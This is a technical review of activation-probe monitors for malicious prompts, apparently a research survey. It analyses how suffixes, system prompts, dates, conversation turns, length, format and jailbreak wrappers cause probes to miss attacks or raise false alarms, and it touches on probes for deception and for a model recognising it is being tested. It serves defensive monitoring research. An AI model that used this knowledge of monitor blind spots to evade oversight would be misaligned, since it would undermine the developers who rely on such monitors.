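The wording of a suffix may not matter if any fixed text stabilises the readout. David and Fomin tested this in October 2026 with suffixes of similar length on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and held each dataset out of training before testing on it. The table shows how three suffixes changed the single-position probe's results compared with no suffix. The neutral suffix is the reminder to read the message carefully.

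| Model | Measure | Neutral suffix | Classify as A or B | Classify as malicious or benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | AUC | −0.4 points | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| Llama | Detection at 1% false alarms | −9.1 | −8.4 | +19.6 |
| Qwen | AUC | +0.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen | Detection at 1% false alarms | +4.7 | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| Gemma | AUC | +0.6 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Gemma | Detection at 1% false alarms | +17.3 | +17.6 | +24.2 |

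The meaningless labels do about as well as the real ones by AUC on all three models. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, average detection on Llama rose from about 31% without a suffix to about 51% with the real labels, and fell to about 22% with the meaningless labels A and B. This measure is noisy, but the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets. A developer who looked only at AUC could choose a suffix that makes a deployed monitor worse.

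On Gemma, the suffix helps partly because it aligns the directions that separate malicious from benign prompts in different attack datasets. Without a suffix, these directions are nearly perpendicular from one dataset to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With a request to classify, the similarity rises to 0.90, so a probe trained on some datasets works better on others. This doesn't explain the gain on Llama, whose directions already transferred well without a suffix. David and Fomin argue that models with well-aligned directions have little to gain, but the single-position probe on Llama gained the most AUC of the three.

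The neutral suffix has a weak effect on Llama only with the single-position probe. When David and Fomin pooled over all tokens at the same layer, the neutral suffix raised AUC by 1.7 to 2.6 points with all four pooling methods. Average AUC across the four was 92.8 without a suffix, 94.8 with the neutral one, 94.8 with A and B, and 94.6 with the real labels. So for pooled probes on Llama, almost any reasonable suffix helped, and asking for a classification gave no measurable further improvement.

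The two suffix studies found opposite effects for the neutral suffix. It raised detection at 1% false alarms on left-out datasets by 8.4 points in the typo study and lowered it by 9.1 points in the later study. Both used a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On the four datasets that appear in both sets of results, the later study's average still fell, from 34.4% to 28.1%, so the difference doesn't come just from testing on other attacks.

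The choice of benign prompts may account for some of it. The earlier study set the threshold on each left-out dataset's own benign prompts, and the later one used a shared pool for all datasets. AgentDojo, one of the earlier test sets, has only about 50 benign prompts, so a single prompt decides the 1% threshold. A shared pool avoids this, but it also lets a probe benefit from general differences between the attack dataset and the benign datasets.

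The two studies also trained their probes on different data, about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets in one and roughly 19,500 from 13 in the other. Their suffixes differed in wording too, and all the later ones open with a phrase announcing a critical reminder, which could make harmless prompts look more alarming. These differences make it safer to treat the two findings separately. A neutral suffix protects a single-position probe from typos on familiar data, but it may or may not help the probe recognise unfamiliar attacks.

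### The system prompt

A system prompt comes before the user's message, so it can affect the readout token. The direct evidence for harmfulness probes concerns the current date, which some chat templates automatically insert into the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to detect harmful and jailbreak prompts and set their thresholds to a 1% false-alarm rate under one date. They then rescored the same 2,556 held-out prompts under 25 other dates, changing nothing else.

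With the date set to mid-December 2024 or mid-January, the dates between 2024 and 2026 that changed the model's outputs most, the probes missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% under the original date. They also raised fewer false alarms than with nine other dates from the same period. With a date in 1963, the probes still caught the jailbreaks in the test set but flagged 10% to 12% of benign prompts. These figures are averages over layers 15 to 28. Zahran and colleagues chose those layers after seeing where false alarms rose, so the averages may overstate the effect for a typical layer.

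When misses rise while false alarms fall, all the scores have probably shifted in one direction, and a new threshold could correct much of that. But the date in the template changes every day, so a threshold set on one day may not suit another. The developer can avoid this by fixing the date.

The 1963 result also suggests that these probes partly track refusal. The same model refused 6% of the safe questions in XSTest under the original date and 18% to 22% under 1963 and a few other distant dates. If the probe's weights overlap with the refusal direction, a date that makes the model more likely to refuse would also raise the scores of harmless prompts. Zahran and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Realistic dates caused no significant change in refusals of safe questions.

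A role in the system prompt could have a larger effect than a date. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) examined QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in three roles that an automated research system might assign, such as web explorer and writing assistant, and reports that assigning a role pushed the activations toward the region where the model doesn't refuse. Its probes read tokens that the model generated, so the result doesn't show how much a role would change a probe's score at the end of the prompt. The result does suggest that a template-token probe, which partly follows refusal, would score the same request lower in an agent than in an ordinary chat.

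The figure is much larger for deception probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens to average. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompt accounted for 71.0%.

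However, the 70.6% figure measures how much the result depends on which system prompts the researcher chose to define the probe's two classes, not what happens to a finished probe when a system prompt changes. The training method shows the model the same factual statement twice, once after a system prompt that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for deception, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. A harmfulness probe normally gets its labels from the requests themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how much a system prompt would move its score.

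The experiment shows that activations retain information about a system prompt well after it ends. The two versions of each example have the same response text, so the probe can separate them only through the system prompt's effect on activations at the response tokens. A harmfulness probe could pick up this signal if one class in its training data shared a system prompt, as the Mosscap attacks do.

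The role markers in the template also matter by themselves. David and colleagues placed the same suffix either inside the user's turn or in a system block after it, and measured how far a typo in the user's message rotated the activation at the end of the suffix. In the last layer, the rotation was about 9 degrees smaller with the suffix in the system block, roughly half as large as with it in the user's turn. The words were the same, so the difference came from the template. They measured activations on 100 ordinary prompts, and the effect on probe scores could be smaller.

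Published probe tests often omit the system prompt. Mishra and colleagues ran all 15 models without one, so their comparison of positions may not apply to products with long developer instructions. A developer would have to collect activations under the real system prompt to find out.

### First turn or later turn

In a later turn, the activations at the end of the prompt also reflect the earlier messages and the model's replies. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a harmful request across turns. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, and a collection of 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks. It argues that a detector must consider the whole conversation, because a single prompt may not contain the harmful intent.

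That paper is about detectors that use gradients, which measure how a small change in the model would affect its output, so its argument applies only partly to activation probes. A probe at the end of the latest message can draw on earlier turns through attention, even if it reads a single token. A probe that pools over the latest user turn can do the same, but it gives no direct weight to the activations of a harmful request made three turns earlier. Pooling over the whole conversation would include that request but also add many harmless tokens.

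The available measurements don't isolate the effect of the number of turns. In the Gemini study, even the selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, but those attacks also differ from the single-turn ones in content. The clearest failure on harmless conversations is on APIGen-MT, a dataset of 2,500 benign multi-turn conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. When David and colleagues left it out of training, each of their five probes falsely flagged more than 97% of it at a threshold of 0.5.

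Tool calls, as well as the number of turns, may have caused these errors. The malicious training data included thousands of attacks on tool-using agents, so a probe may have learned to associate tool calls with attacks. In Kale and Vishwanath's injection tests, position in the conversation already strongly predicted the label. Adding harmless tool conversations to the training data would probably remove many of these errors, but it wouldn't show whether the turns or the tool calls had caused them.

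David and Fomin left multi-turn conversations and tool transcripts out of their suffix experiments and call any extension to them conjecture. The suffix might help, since it puts the same words before the readout in every conversation, but it would not remove the influence of earlier turns, because the suffix tokens also attend to them.

### Text before and after the request

A request's position within a message matters because the readout usually comes at the end. If a document precedes the request, the request's last token is close to the readout. If the document follows the request, information about the request has to be carried forward across many unrelated tokens to reach the readout.

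A harmful request may affect later activations for longer than a typo does. A typo changes the activation at one token, but the model soon recovers the intended word, so later activations should differ little. The request's meaning, however, remains relevant to the reply. The probe with a 30-token suffix still caught 99.26% of malicious prompts on familiar data, so a short stretch of neutral text after the request doesn't necessarily hide it, at least if the probe was trained with the same text in place.

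Jailbreak wrappers are harder. For jailbreaks that a probe had missed at the final token, *Before the Last Token* used the probe to score the tokens of the original request inside the wrapper. The table gives the highest score within the request and the score at the final token.

| Model | Missed jailbreaks with the request located | Highest score in the request | Score at the final token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
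| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 of 250 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 65 of 118 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 127 of 328 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

The final scores are low because the sample contains only jailbreaks that the probe missed at the final token. The high scores within the request are more informative, and suggest that the model's activations carried the harmful signal at the request but that it was weak or absent along the probe's direction by the end of the prompt. With Llama, when the harmful request was the whole prompt, the final token still scored 0.929 on SorryBench requests and 0.982 on AdvBench requests, so a drop this large isn't a general feature of the final token.

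Two things limit the conclusion. First, the highest score across many tokens is usually higher than the score at one fixed token, so a benign request could also have a high maximum. Second, the search found the request only when the wrapper contained its exact tokens, which was true of 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks. Wrappers that rephrase or encode a request may hide it from the probe at every token.

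The same experiment can't separate the effect of the request's position from the effect of the wrapper's meaning, because a jailbreak template often contains instructions to play a role or ignore the model's rules. Replacing the template with a neutral document would isolate the effect of position. The Gemini study used code as the neutral document but didn't separate its results by placement.

A score read from a single token also becomes less reliable as the text continues past the prompt. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked harmfulness scores token by token and found that the maximum and the average stayed stable while the last-token score did not. Pooling scores across tokens therefore makes the result depend less on where the text ends.

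## Testing a probe with controlled changes of length, format and position

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so a developer has to control nuisance variables separately to find out which ones a probe relies on. The simplest test doesn't need the probe.

### A baseline that ignores content

The developer trains a classifier to predict the harmful label from nuisance variables alone, using the same training and test split as the probe. The classifier's inputs for each prompt are the number of tokens, the counts of code fences, bullet points, headings and line breaks, and a flag for whether there is a system prompt. An AUC near 0.5 means that these variables, at least in this form, don't predict the label in that dataset. An AUC of 0.8 means that a probe could have got much of its performance from them.

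Length alone often predicts the label to some degree. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same themes. The harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the benign ones 73.8. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that this small difference gives an AUC of 0.654. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, got 0.799 from length and 0.993 from word counts on the harmful and harmless instructions from a study of refusal.

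A strong baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show that the probe uses it. The baseline can also score higher than any shortcut available to the probe would allow. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested probes for injected instructions in a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites from screenshots and page text. The probes had AUCs of 0.705 when the injection was in the page text and 0.771 when it was in a tool's output, while a baseline using four numbers scored 1.000 on both. But one of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. That difference is 0 for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one, so the perfect score follows from how the test pairs its prompts. A deployed monitor has no clean version to compare with. A baseline for harmfulness probes should therefore use only numbers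 that a probe could plausibly recover from a single prompt.

A weak baseline doesn't clear the probe either, because it covers only the variables on the developer's list and can't detect a distribution shift.

### Scores and length among benign prompts

The next test uses the probe's scores on benign prompts and fits

score = a + β·log₂(n) + error

where n is the number of tokens. The slope β is the average change in score when a prompt's length doubles. Leaving out the harmful prompts matters, because if they are longer and score higher, the slope would mix the effect of harm with the effect of length.

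A modest slope can cause many false alarms. Suppose benign scores at 100 tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. With β = 0.2, the mean rises to 1.0 after five doublings, at 3,200 tokens. If the spread stays the same, the threshold flags 9.2% of benign prompts at that length. The slope describes only the average, and a probe that takes a maximum over tokens can have a stable average while its tail grows. The developer should therefore also compute the share of prompts flagged in each length range.

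*Before the Last Token* reports the rank correlation between prompt length and a score that follows activations through the whole prompt instead of reading only the final token. Among XSTest questions, the correlation was 0.31 for Llama, 0.30 for Mistral and 0.48 for OLMo3. Among jailbreaks, it was between −0.03 and 0.29. Longer XSTest questions tended to score higher, but even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in ranks, so the score isn't just a measure of length.

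The regression can't establish that length causes the change. Long benign prompts often contain contracts, articles or code, while short ones are mostly questions, so the slope may reflect subject matter.

### Matching lengths

Histogram matching removes a length confound from the training data before the probe is trained. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied it to two sets of prompts with median lengths of 248 and 113 characters. She divided the lengths in the longer set into 30 percentile bins and counted the prompts in each. She then drew the same number of prompts from the other set in each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per set.

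Zhang and colleagues tested the gap between how often models refuse harmful and benign requests, using a method that keeps all the data. They shuffled the harmful and benign labels only among prompts of similar length and recomputed the gap, which shows how large a gap length and chance can produce together. An ordinary shuffle would also break the link between length and label, so it can't rule out length as the explanation. Matching on length changed the gap by at most 0.024 in four models. This result is about the models' behaviour, and a probe on the same prompts could still use length.

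Prompts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. If prose has four characters per token and a table full of markup has three, two prompts of 1,200 characters have 300 and 400 tokens. The difference doesn't always matter. Zhang and colleagues replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which roughly quadrupled the number of tokens per character, but the AUC from length only moved from 0.654 to between 0.647 and 0.651. The increase was nearly uniform, so long prompts stayed long relative to the others. Markup adds tokens to some prompts and not to others, so tests of format should match prompts by token count.

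### Crossing format with the label

Devbunova's study is the clearest published example of a crossed design for format. Her probe scores whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use, rather than whether it is harmful. Detecting tests matters because a model that recognises one might behave differently during it. Test prompts usually look like exam questions and ordinary prompts like chat messages, so format and label are correlated in the usual training data.

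To separate them, Devbunova built four groups of prompts. The exam-format test questions came from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for dialogue reasoning. For the fourth group, a language model rewrote the ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and left out requests that didn't fit any benchmark format.

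The probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many prompts it classified as tests at layer 24 after two kinds of training.

| Training data | Tests, exam format | Tests, conversational | Ordinary, chat format | Ordinary, exam format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam-format tests and ordinary chat only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
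| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With the usual training data, the probe's decisions followed format almost completely. It misclassified 94.5% of the ordinary requests rewritten in exam format and missed every conversational test. At other layers, the error on the rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6%. Length can't explain these errors, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups. A formal tone can't either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when the rewriting made them sound academic without adding a benchmark structure.

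Training on all four groups cut the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. Format no longer predicted the label, so the probe had to rely on other information, which the activations evidently contained.

The 7.2% is weaker evidence about new data than the 94.5%, because it comes from a random 80/20 split of the same four groups. Each group has its own source, so a probe could learn to recognise the sources instead of the difference between tests and ordinary use. A random split may also put a ShareGPT request in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set, with the same label. The length matching covered only the main contrast, and the conversational test prompts were shorter than the other groups, so the probe could again have used length as a cue.

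The same doubt arises because both probes classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although these are test sets. Short harmful commands may read like something a user would type, but a probe that had learned to recognise MuTual and the three benchmarks would also be expected to give this result.

A harmfulness version of this experiment would use harmful and benign requests, each in plain prose and in a marked-up format. The first probe would be trained on two groups that confound harmfulness with format, such as harmful prose and benign marked-up requests, and its errors would be measured on the other two. A second probe would be trained on all four groups and tested on prompts from datasets not used in training.

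### Paired changes to the same request

A crossed design is more precise when every cell contains the same requests. For request i, the paired change is

d_i = score of the changed version − score of the original

The developer reports the average of d_i, its standard error and the number of prompts that crossed the threshold in each direction. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for scores across requests and 0.5 for the effect of a format change. Comparing 200 plain prompts with 200 different formatted ones gives a standard error of 0.2. Scoring the same 200 prompts with and without the formatting reduces it to 0.035.

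Counts of threshold crossings need more care. If k prompts cross in one direction and none in the other, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 2^(1−k). That is 0.06 for five prompts and 0.016 for seven, which are the p-values Zhang and colleagues report for two comparisons of refusals.

When the label and one nuisance variable each have two settings, three numbers summarise the average scores. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* uses them for 100 harmful and 100 benign goals, each presented alone and inside a jailbreak wrapper. Write μ₁₀ for the average score of harmful plain prompts, μ₀₁ for benign wrapped prompts, and so on:

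harm effect = ½[(μ₁₀ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₀₁)]

wrapper effect = ½[(μ₀₁ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₁₀)]

interaction = (μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) − (μ₀₁ − μ₀₀)

For its main score on Llama, the harm effect was 0.521, the wrapper effect −0.094 and the interaction −0.257. These effects imply that wrapping raised benign scores by about 0.03 and lowered harmful scores by about 0.22, so AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. The wrapper effect averages these two changes, and a developer who reported only that average would miss most of the problem.

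That score is computed from attention at a fixed place in the system prompt, so the wrapper can't change the readout position. The effect sizes therefore don't carry over directly to a probe on the last token. The wrappers also contain instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate length or format.

Padding is the usual way to change a prompt's length without changing the request. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used it to test a measure of deception in model activations, because prompts that instruct the model to lie are longer than plain questions. On 20 geography facts, the study added repeated "Note:" tokens to the plain questions until the token counts matched. The score, which measures how many directions the activations spread over, still separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 1.0. But padding raised the average score of honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for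 lies, so length accounted for about a quarter of the original gap. The AUC didn't show this because it was already at its maximum.

Filler can also distort the result. In the same study, Nyoma trained deception probes on one model and tested them on another. Padding barely affected transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, where AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But the AUC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every pair of honest and deceptive examples in the wrong order. The padding had moved Phi-3's honest and deceptive activations much further apart than those of the other models. Nyoma leaves open whether the original transfer relied on length or the filler caused the drop. Long runs of a repeated word are rare in real prompts, so ordinary text from several sources makes better padding.

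Li and colleagues show why a probe also needs a control that looks like the attack. One of their probes detected malicious banners in screenshots with an AUC of 0.998 against clean pages. It flagged banners just as well when the malicious text was replaced with scrambled characters in the same place, font and colour. The AUC for malicious against scrambled banners was 0.489, close to chance. It was 0.718 against harmless instructions in the same banner and 0.990 against a blank rectangle.

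The probe therefore responded mostly to the presence of text in a banner, though the 0.718 is consistent with some sensitivity to what the text asked. The test set had only 20 browsing tasks, and the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647. The scrambled text kept the attack's punctuation and character set, so the test doesn't separate their effects from that of the amount of text. The equivalent control for a harmfulness probe would directly compare a harmful request with a harmless one in the same wrapper, with the same markup and number of tokens.

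A single edit can contain two changes. An encoded prompt usually comes with a template that tells the model about the encoding, so Zhang and colleagues added a condition with the template around ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% of benign requests in plain text, 83% with only the template and 99% with both the template and the encoding. Qwen2.5-7B refused 11%, 12% and 33% in the same three conditions. The template caused most of the change in Llama and almost none in Qwen. These figures are refusal rates, not probe scores, but code fences and the instructions around them should be tested separately for the same reason.

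### Why one wording per condition is not enough

A test with thousands of requests can still be unreliable if it has only one system prompt or one filler text. Noël measured how much the wording of a condition affects probes that detect evaluation prompts. He wrote six announcements that the model is being tested and six descriptions of ordinary use, then placed them around identical task text. Each of the 36 pairings gave a probe whose weights were the difference between the average activations under the two wordings. Noël then recorded how well each probe separated 400 other prompts in each of four Qwen2.5 models.

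The choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in these results, and much of the rest came from how each model responded to each wording. Two probes built with the same wording from different task items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while probes with different wordings averaged 0.37. Whether probes seemed to work better in larger models also depended on the wording, since the correlation between model size and probe performance was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15.

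More test prompts would hardly make comparisons between models more reliable. Noël estimated the reliability of these comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.018 with one wording and one sample of prompts, 0.021 with one wording and unlimited prompts, and 0.541 with unlimited wordings. These values come from four models in one family. In two other families, the model also accounted for a small share of the variation, but the reliability figures differed.

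Noël varied the wordings that define the probe's two classes, as in the deception study, where most of the variation came from the system prompt. A trained harmfulness probe may be less sensitive to wording. But if a test uses only one system prompt, its result may be specific to that prompt, and adding more user requests won't reveal this.

### Errors in the test itself

Rewriting a prompt to change its format can also change its content. In Devbunova's study, some of the rewritten requests contained answers that the rewriting model had added. Before she removed them, the probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Afterwards, it classified 94% to 95% that way. The leaked answers had made the format effect look smaller, perhaps because they changed the end of the prompt, where the probe reads. Benign rewrites of harmful requests, like those that showed the effect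 of phrasing, need the same inspection. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) placed harmful requests and harmless counterparts at the same position in four wrappers and found two defective counterparts, one of them still harmful. Removing both pairs changed its main results by less than a percentage point.

Invisible characters can also affect results. Noël found that Windows-style line endings had survived a file conversion, altered the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result. Comparing the token sequences of two versions before running the model catches such errors.

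Putting versions of the same request in both training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) trains a probe on plain harmful and benign prompts and applies it to encoded versions without retraining, so the probe can't learn how the encoding affects each class. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design and got nearly perfect separation in all four models, but then found that the probe had trained on the plain versions of the test requests. If a model can decode a request, its encoded and plain versions have similar activations, so the probe can recognise the request itself. Zhang and colleagues then held the test requests out of training, got AUCs between 0.618 and 0.811, and withdrew the earlier result. All versions of a request must therefore stay on the same side of the split.

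Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results also inflates a probe's score. *Unread or Unenforced?* reads each prompt at the end of the request and at the end of the template, which is a good way to compare readout positions, but it reports the best combination of layer and position. Noël tested the effect of such choices by building probes from randomly flipped labels. With the best layer chosen the same way, these probes reached 70% to 116% of the published values they were compared with.

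A probe can have a good AUC on new prompts even if its original threshold no longer suits them. The mid-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) separated harmful from benign benchmark prompts with an AUC of 0.933. Its threshold flagged 1.8% of the benign prompts used to set it, but 26% of the 100 benign benchmark prompts (95% interval roughly 18% to 35%). A controlled test should therefore keep the deployed threshold in every condition and report the errors at that threshold alongside AUC.

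### An example with 54 cells

Suppose a developer wants to test a probe that reads the last token of the user's message. The test varies four properties.

| Property | Settings |
| --- | --- |
| Total length | 200, 2,000 or 20,000 tokens |
| Format | plain paragraphs, markdown with headings and bullets, or a code block |
| System prompt | absent or present |
| Place of the request in the message | start, middle or end |

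There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations, or cells. The developer takes 400 requests that are not in the training data, 200 harmful and 200 benign on the same topics, and writes each in all 54 versions. That makes 21,600 prompts with about 160 million tokens.

The total length includes the system prompt and the markup, so the developer adjusts the filler until the token count is the same in every format. The developer uses ten filler texts and ten system prompts, spread evenly over the harmful and benign requests, so that one unusual text doesn't determine the result. Each request keeps the same filler text in every cell, so that a different filler text can't cause the changes between paired scores. The developer also scores the filler without a request, because filler that triggers the probe by itself would make the other results hard to interpret.

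The developer chooses one cell as the reference, for example 200 tokens of plain text with no system prompt and the request at the end. They set the threshold using a separate set of benign prompts in this form and then keep it fixed. For each request, they subtract the reference score from the score in each of the other 53 cells. To measure the effect of 20,000-token prompts, they average these changes over the 18 cells with that length, and they do the same for each setting of the other properties. They should compute the averages separately for harmful and benign requests, because a change that lowers only harmful scores would otherwise look smaller than it is.

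Comparing these changes across cells shows whether the variables interact. For example, a system prompt might lower the score at 200 tokens but not at 20,000, or a code block might change the score only when the request is at the end, where the closing fence is next to the readout.

The design measures changes in score well and false-alarm rates badly. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error for one cell is

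√(0.01 × 0.99 / 200) = 0.0070, or 0.7 percentage points

The expected number of false alarms in a cell is only two. If exactly two occur, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, calculated with Wilson's method for small counts, runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points would take 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 9,900 benign prompts per cell, or 534,600 across all 54 cells.

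Looking for the cell with the highest rate makes the problem worse. Even if the true rate is 1% in every cell, there is a 58% chance that at least one of 54 independent cells shows a rate of 3% or more. The cells here share their requests, so they aren't independent and the chance differs, but the highest observed rate will still tend to be above that cell's true rate.

It makes more sense to use the 54 cells to find the settings that change the score, then collect 9,900 benign prompts for each of the two or three cells that matter most in real traffic. These have to be different requests, because rewriting the original 200 fifty times would add little information about other users' prompts. To estimate the uncertainty of averages across cells, the developer should resample whole requests with all their versions, because the 54 scores of one request are not independent.

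If the test reveals a weakness, the developer can add prompts with the settings that caused it to the training data, but then needs a different test. Reusing the same four settings, filler texts and system prompts would repeat the limitation of Devbunova's 7.2%. For a stronger test, the developer could train the probe on plain text and markdown and test it on code blocks, or train it on prompts of 200 and 20,000 tokens and test it on prompts of 2,000, with new requests and filler in each case.

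## How much of the failure on new attacks these variables explain

A new kind of attack usually changes a prompt's length, its layout and the position of the request at once. A role-play jailbreak, for example, is longer than a plain question, may contain headings or numbered rules, and puts the request in the middle of a story. If a probe misses it, any of these changes or the story itself could be responsible.

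Nuisance variables explain most misses on new attacks only if the attacks differ from the training data in length, format or position, these differences change the score when the request stays the same, and the changes are large enough to push most of the missed attacks below the threshold. There is good evidence for the first two conditions. Jailbreaks are usually much longer than plain harmful questions, and edits to length, phrasing or final punctuation change scores in controlled tests. The size of the effect is much less certain, because few studies vary these properties without also changing what the prompt says.

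### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for the cause of the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out tests, which was 8.0 AUC points for Gemma-3-27B, 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models. A probe's weights on raw activations are hard to interpret because each entry of an activation mixes many concepts. Fomin therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or email headers. Llama's list has 131,072 features, with about 47 nonzero at a time.

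Fomin trained a linear probe on these features and measured how much each weight depends on any single dataset:

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

Here w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i. The ratio r_j is the feature's retention, which is negative if the weight changes sign. A feature with a weight of 2.0 on all the data and 0.06 without one dataset has a retention of 0.03. Fomin found a feature with this retention by leaving out jayavibhav, a mixed set of prompt injections and benign prompts.

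Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The Llama share rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts are active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, and mostly help identify a dataset, as a feature for email formatting would identify Enron. The other six are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they look like signs of an attack until a particular dataset is left out.

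Retention doesn't measure whether a feature is a nuisance variable, though. Six shortcuts depend on Mosscap, the password-extraction set. A feature for "asks for a secret" would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, although asking for the secret is what makes those prompts malicious. Retention can also miss real nuisance variables. If attacks were longer than benign prompts in every dataset, a length feature would keep its weight whichever dataset was left out, so its retention would be close to 1.

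### Removing the suspect features

If the shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. Fomin removed the 14 features from the Llama probe, and the average AUC on left-out datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. One dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. Fomin thinks other features compensate because they carry the same information, so the paper doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

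For the same reason, the test doesn't rule out the shortcuts. If hundreds of features each carry a little information about email layout, a probe that loses three of them can still use email layout. The test also used the probe on sparse features, which had a pooled AUC of only 0.838 on left-out datasets, whereas the 8.4-point gap is for the probe on raw activations.

David and Fomin later summarised the study as finding a pooled AUC gap of 8 to 16 points that the shortcuts don't causally account for. The range matches the original, but the causal claim is stronger. The original doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, but it doesn't rule it out either.

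In a second experiment, on raw activations, Fomin removed the 16 directions that the classifier for a prompt's source dataset relied on most, then fitted the probe. This made the overall result 1.75 points worse, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points. If dataset identity were a separate cue that misled the probe, removing those directions should have improved results on unfamiliar datasets. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, which consists of email attacks, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which hides attacks in tool outputs.

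So the directions that identify a dataset also carry information about attacks, and removing them discards that information too. Six other remedies, such as reweighting the datasets or training the probe against a dataset classifier, changed the result by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. Fomin compares these figures with the 8.4-point gap, although the figures appear to be changes in accuracy and the gap is in AUC.

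When AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out of training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out jailbreaks, or injections hidden in documents, lowered accuracy on those categories by at most one point. The larger drop may mean that a probe needs some plain harmful requests in training to recognise others. But AdvBench and HarmBench also supply many of the short malicious prompts, so a probe trained without them could fail because it learned that short prompts are benign.

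Some failures don't come from the prompt alone. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Both models received the same attacks, although each model's chat template wraps them differently. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe on raw activations from layer 50 caught 28.7% of the attacks, and a probe on sparse features from the same layer caught all of them. The activations contained enough information to detect every attack, but the raw-activation probe hadn't learned to use it.

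### Wrappers that move the activation

*Before the Last Token* tests a different explanation, that the wrapper changes what the model represents at the readout position. The study trained probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, then placed held-out requests from SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, inside HarmBench jailbreak templates to make 900 wrapped prompts per model. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests in all three models, but only 64% to 87% of the wrapped ones. They also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so the drop doesn't seem to come from a change of dataset.

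These probes first multiply the activation by a matrix with 64 rows, so they can use only a 64-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional activation space. The study asks how much of a given direction d lies in that part:

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Π projects a vector onto the subspace the probe can use. Across the three models, E is 9.0% to 12.6% for the direction from the average benign training prompt to the average harmful one, and 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction from benign prompts to missed jailbreaks. A random direction would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%, so the probe can use almost none of the difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts.

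Some of this result follows from how the study selected the prompts. A missed jailbreak is one that the probe scored as benign, so it can't differ much from benign prompts in directions the probe weights heavily. The comparison would be more convincing if it used all wrapped prompts, including the ones the probe caught. Widening the probe mostly didn't help, which is easier to explain. A wider probe can use more directions, but the plain training prompts don't show which of them matter for wrapped requests.

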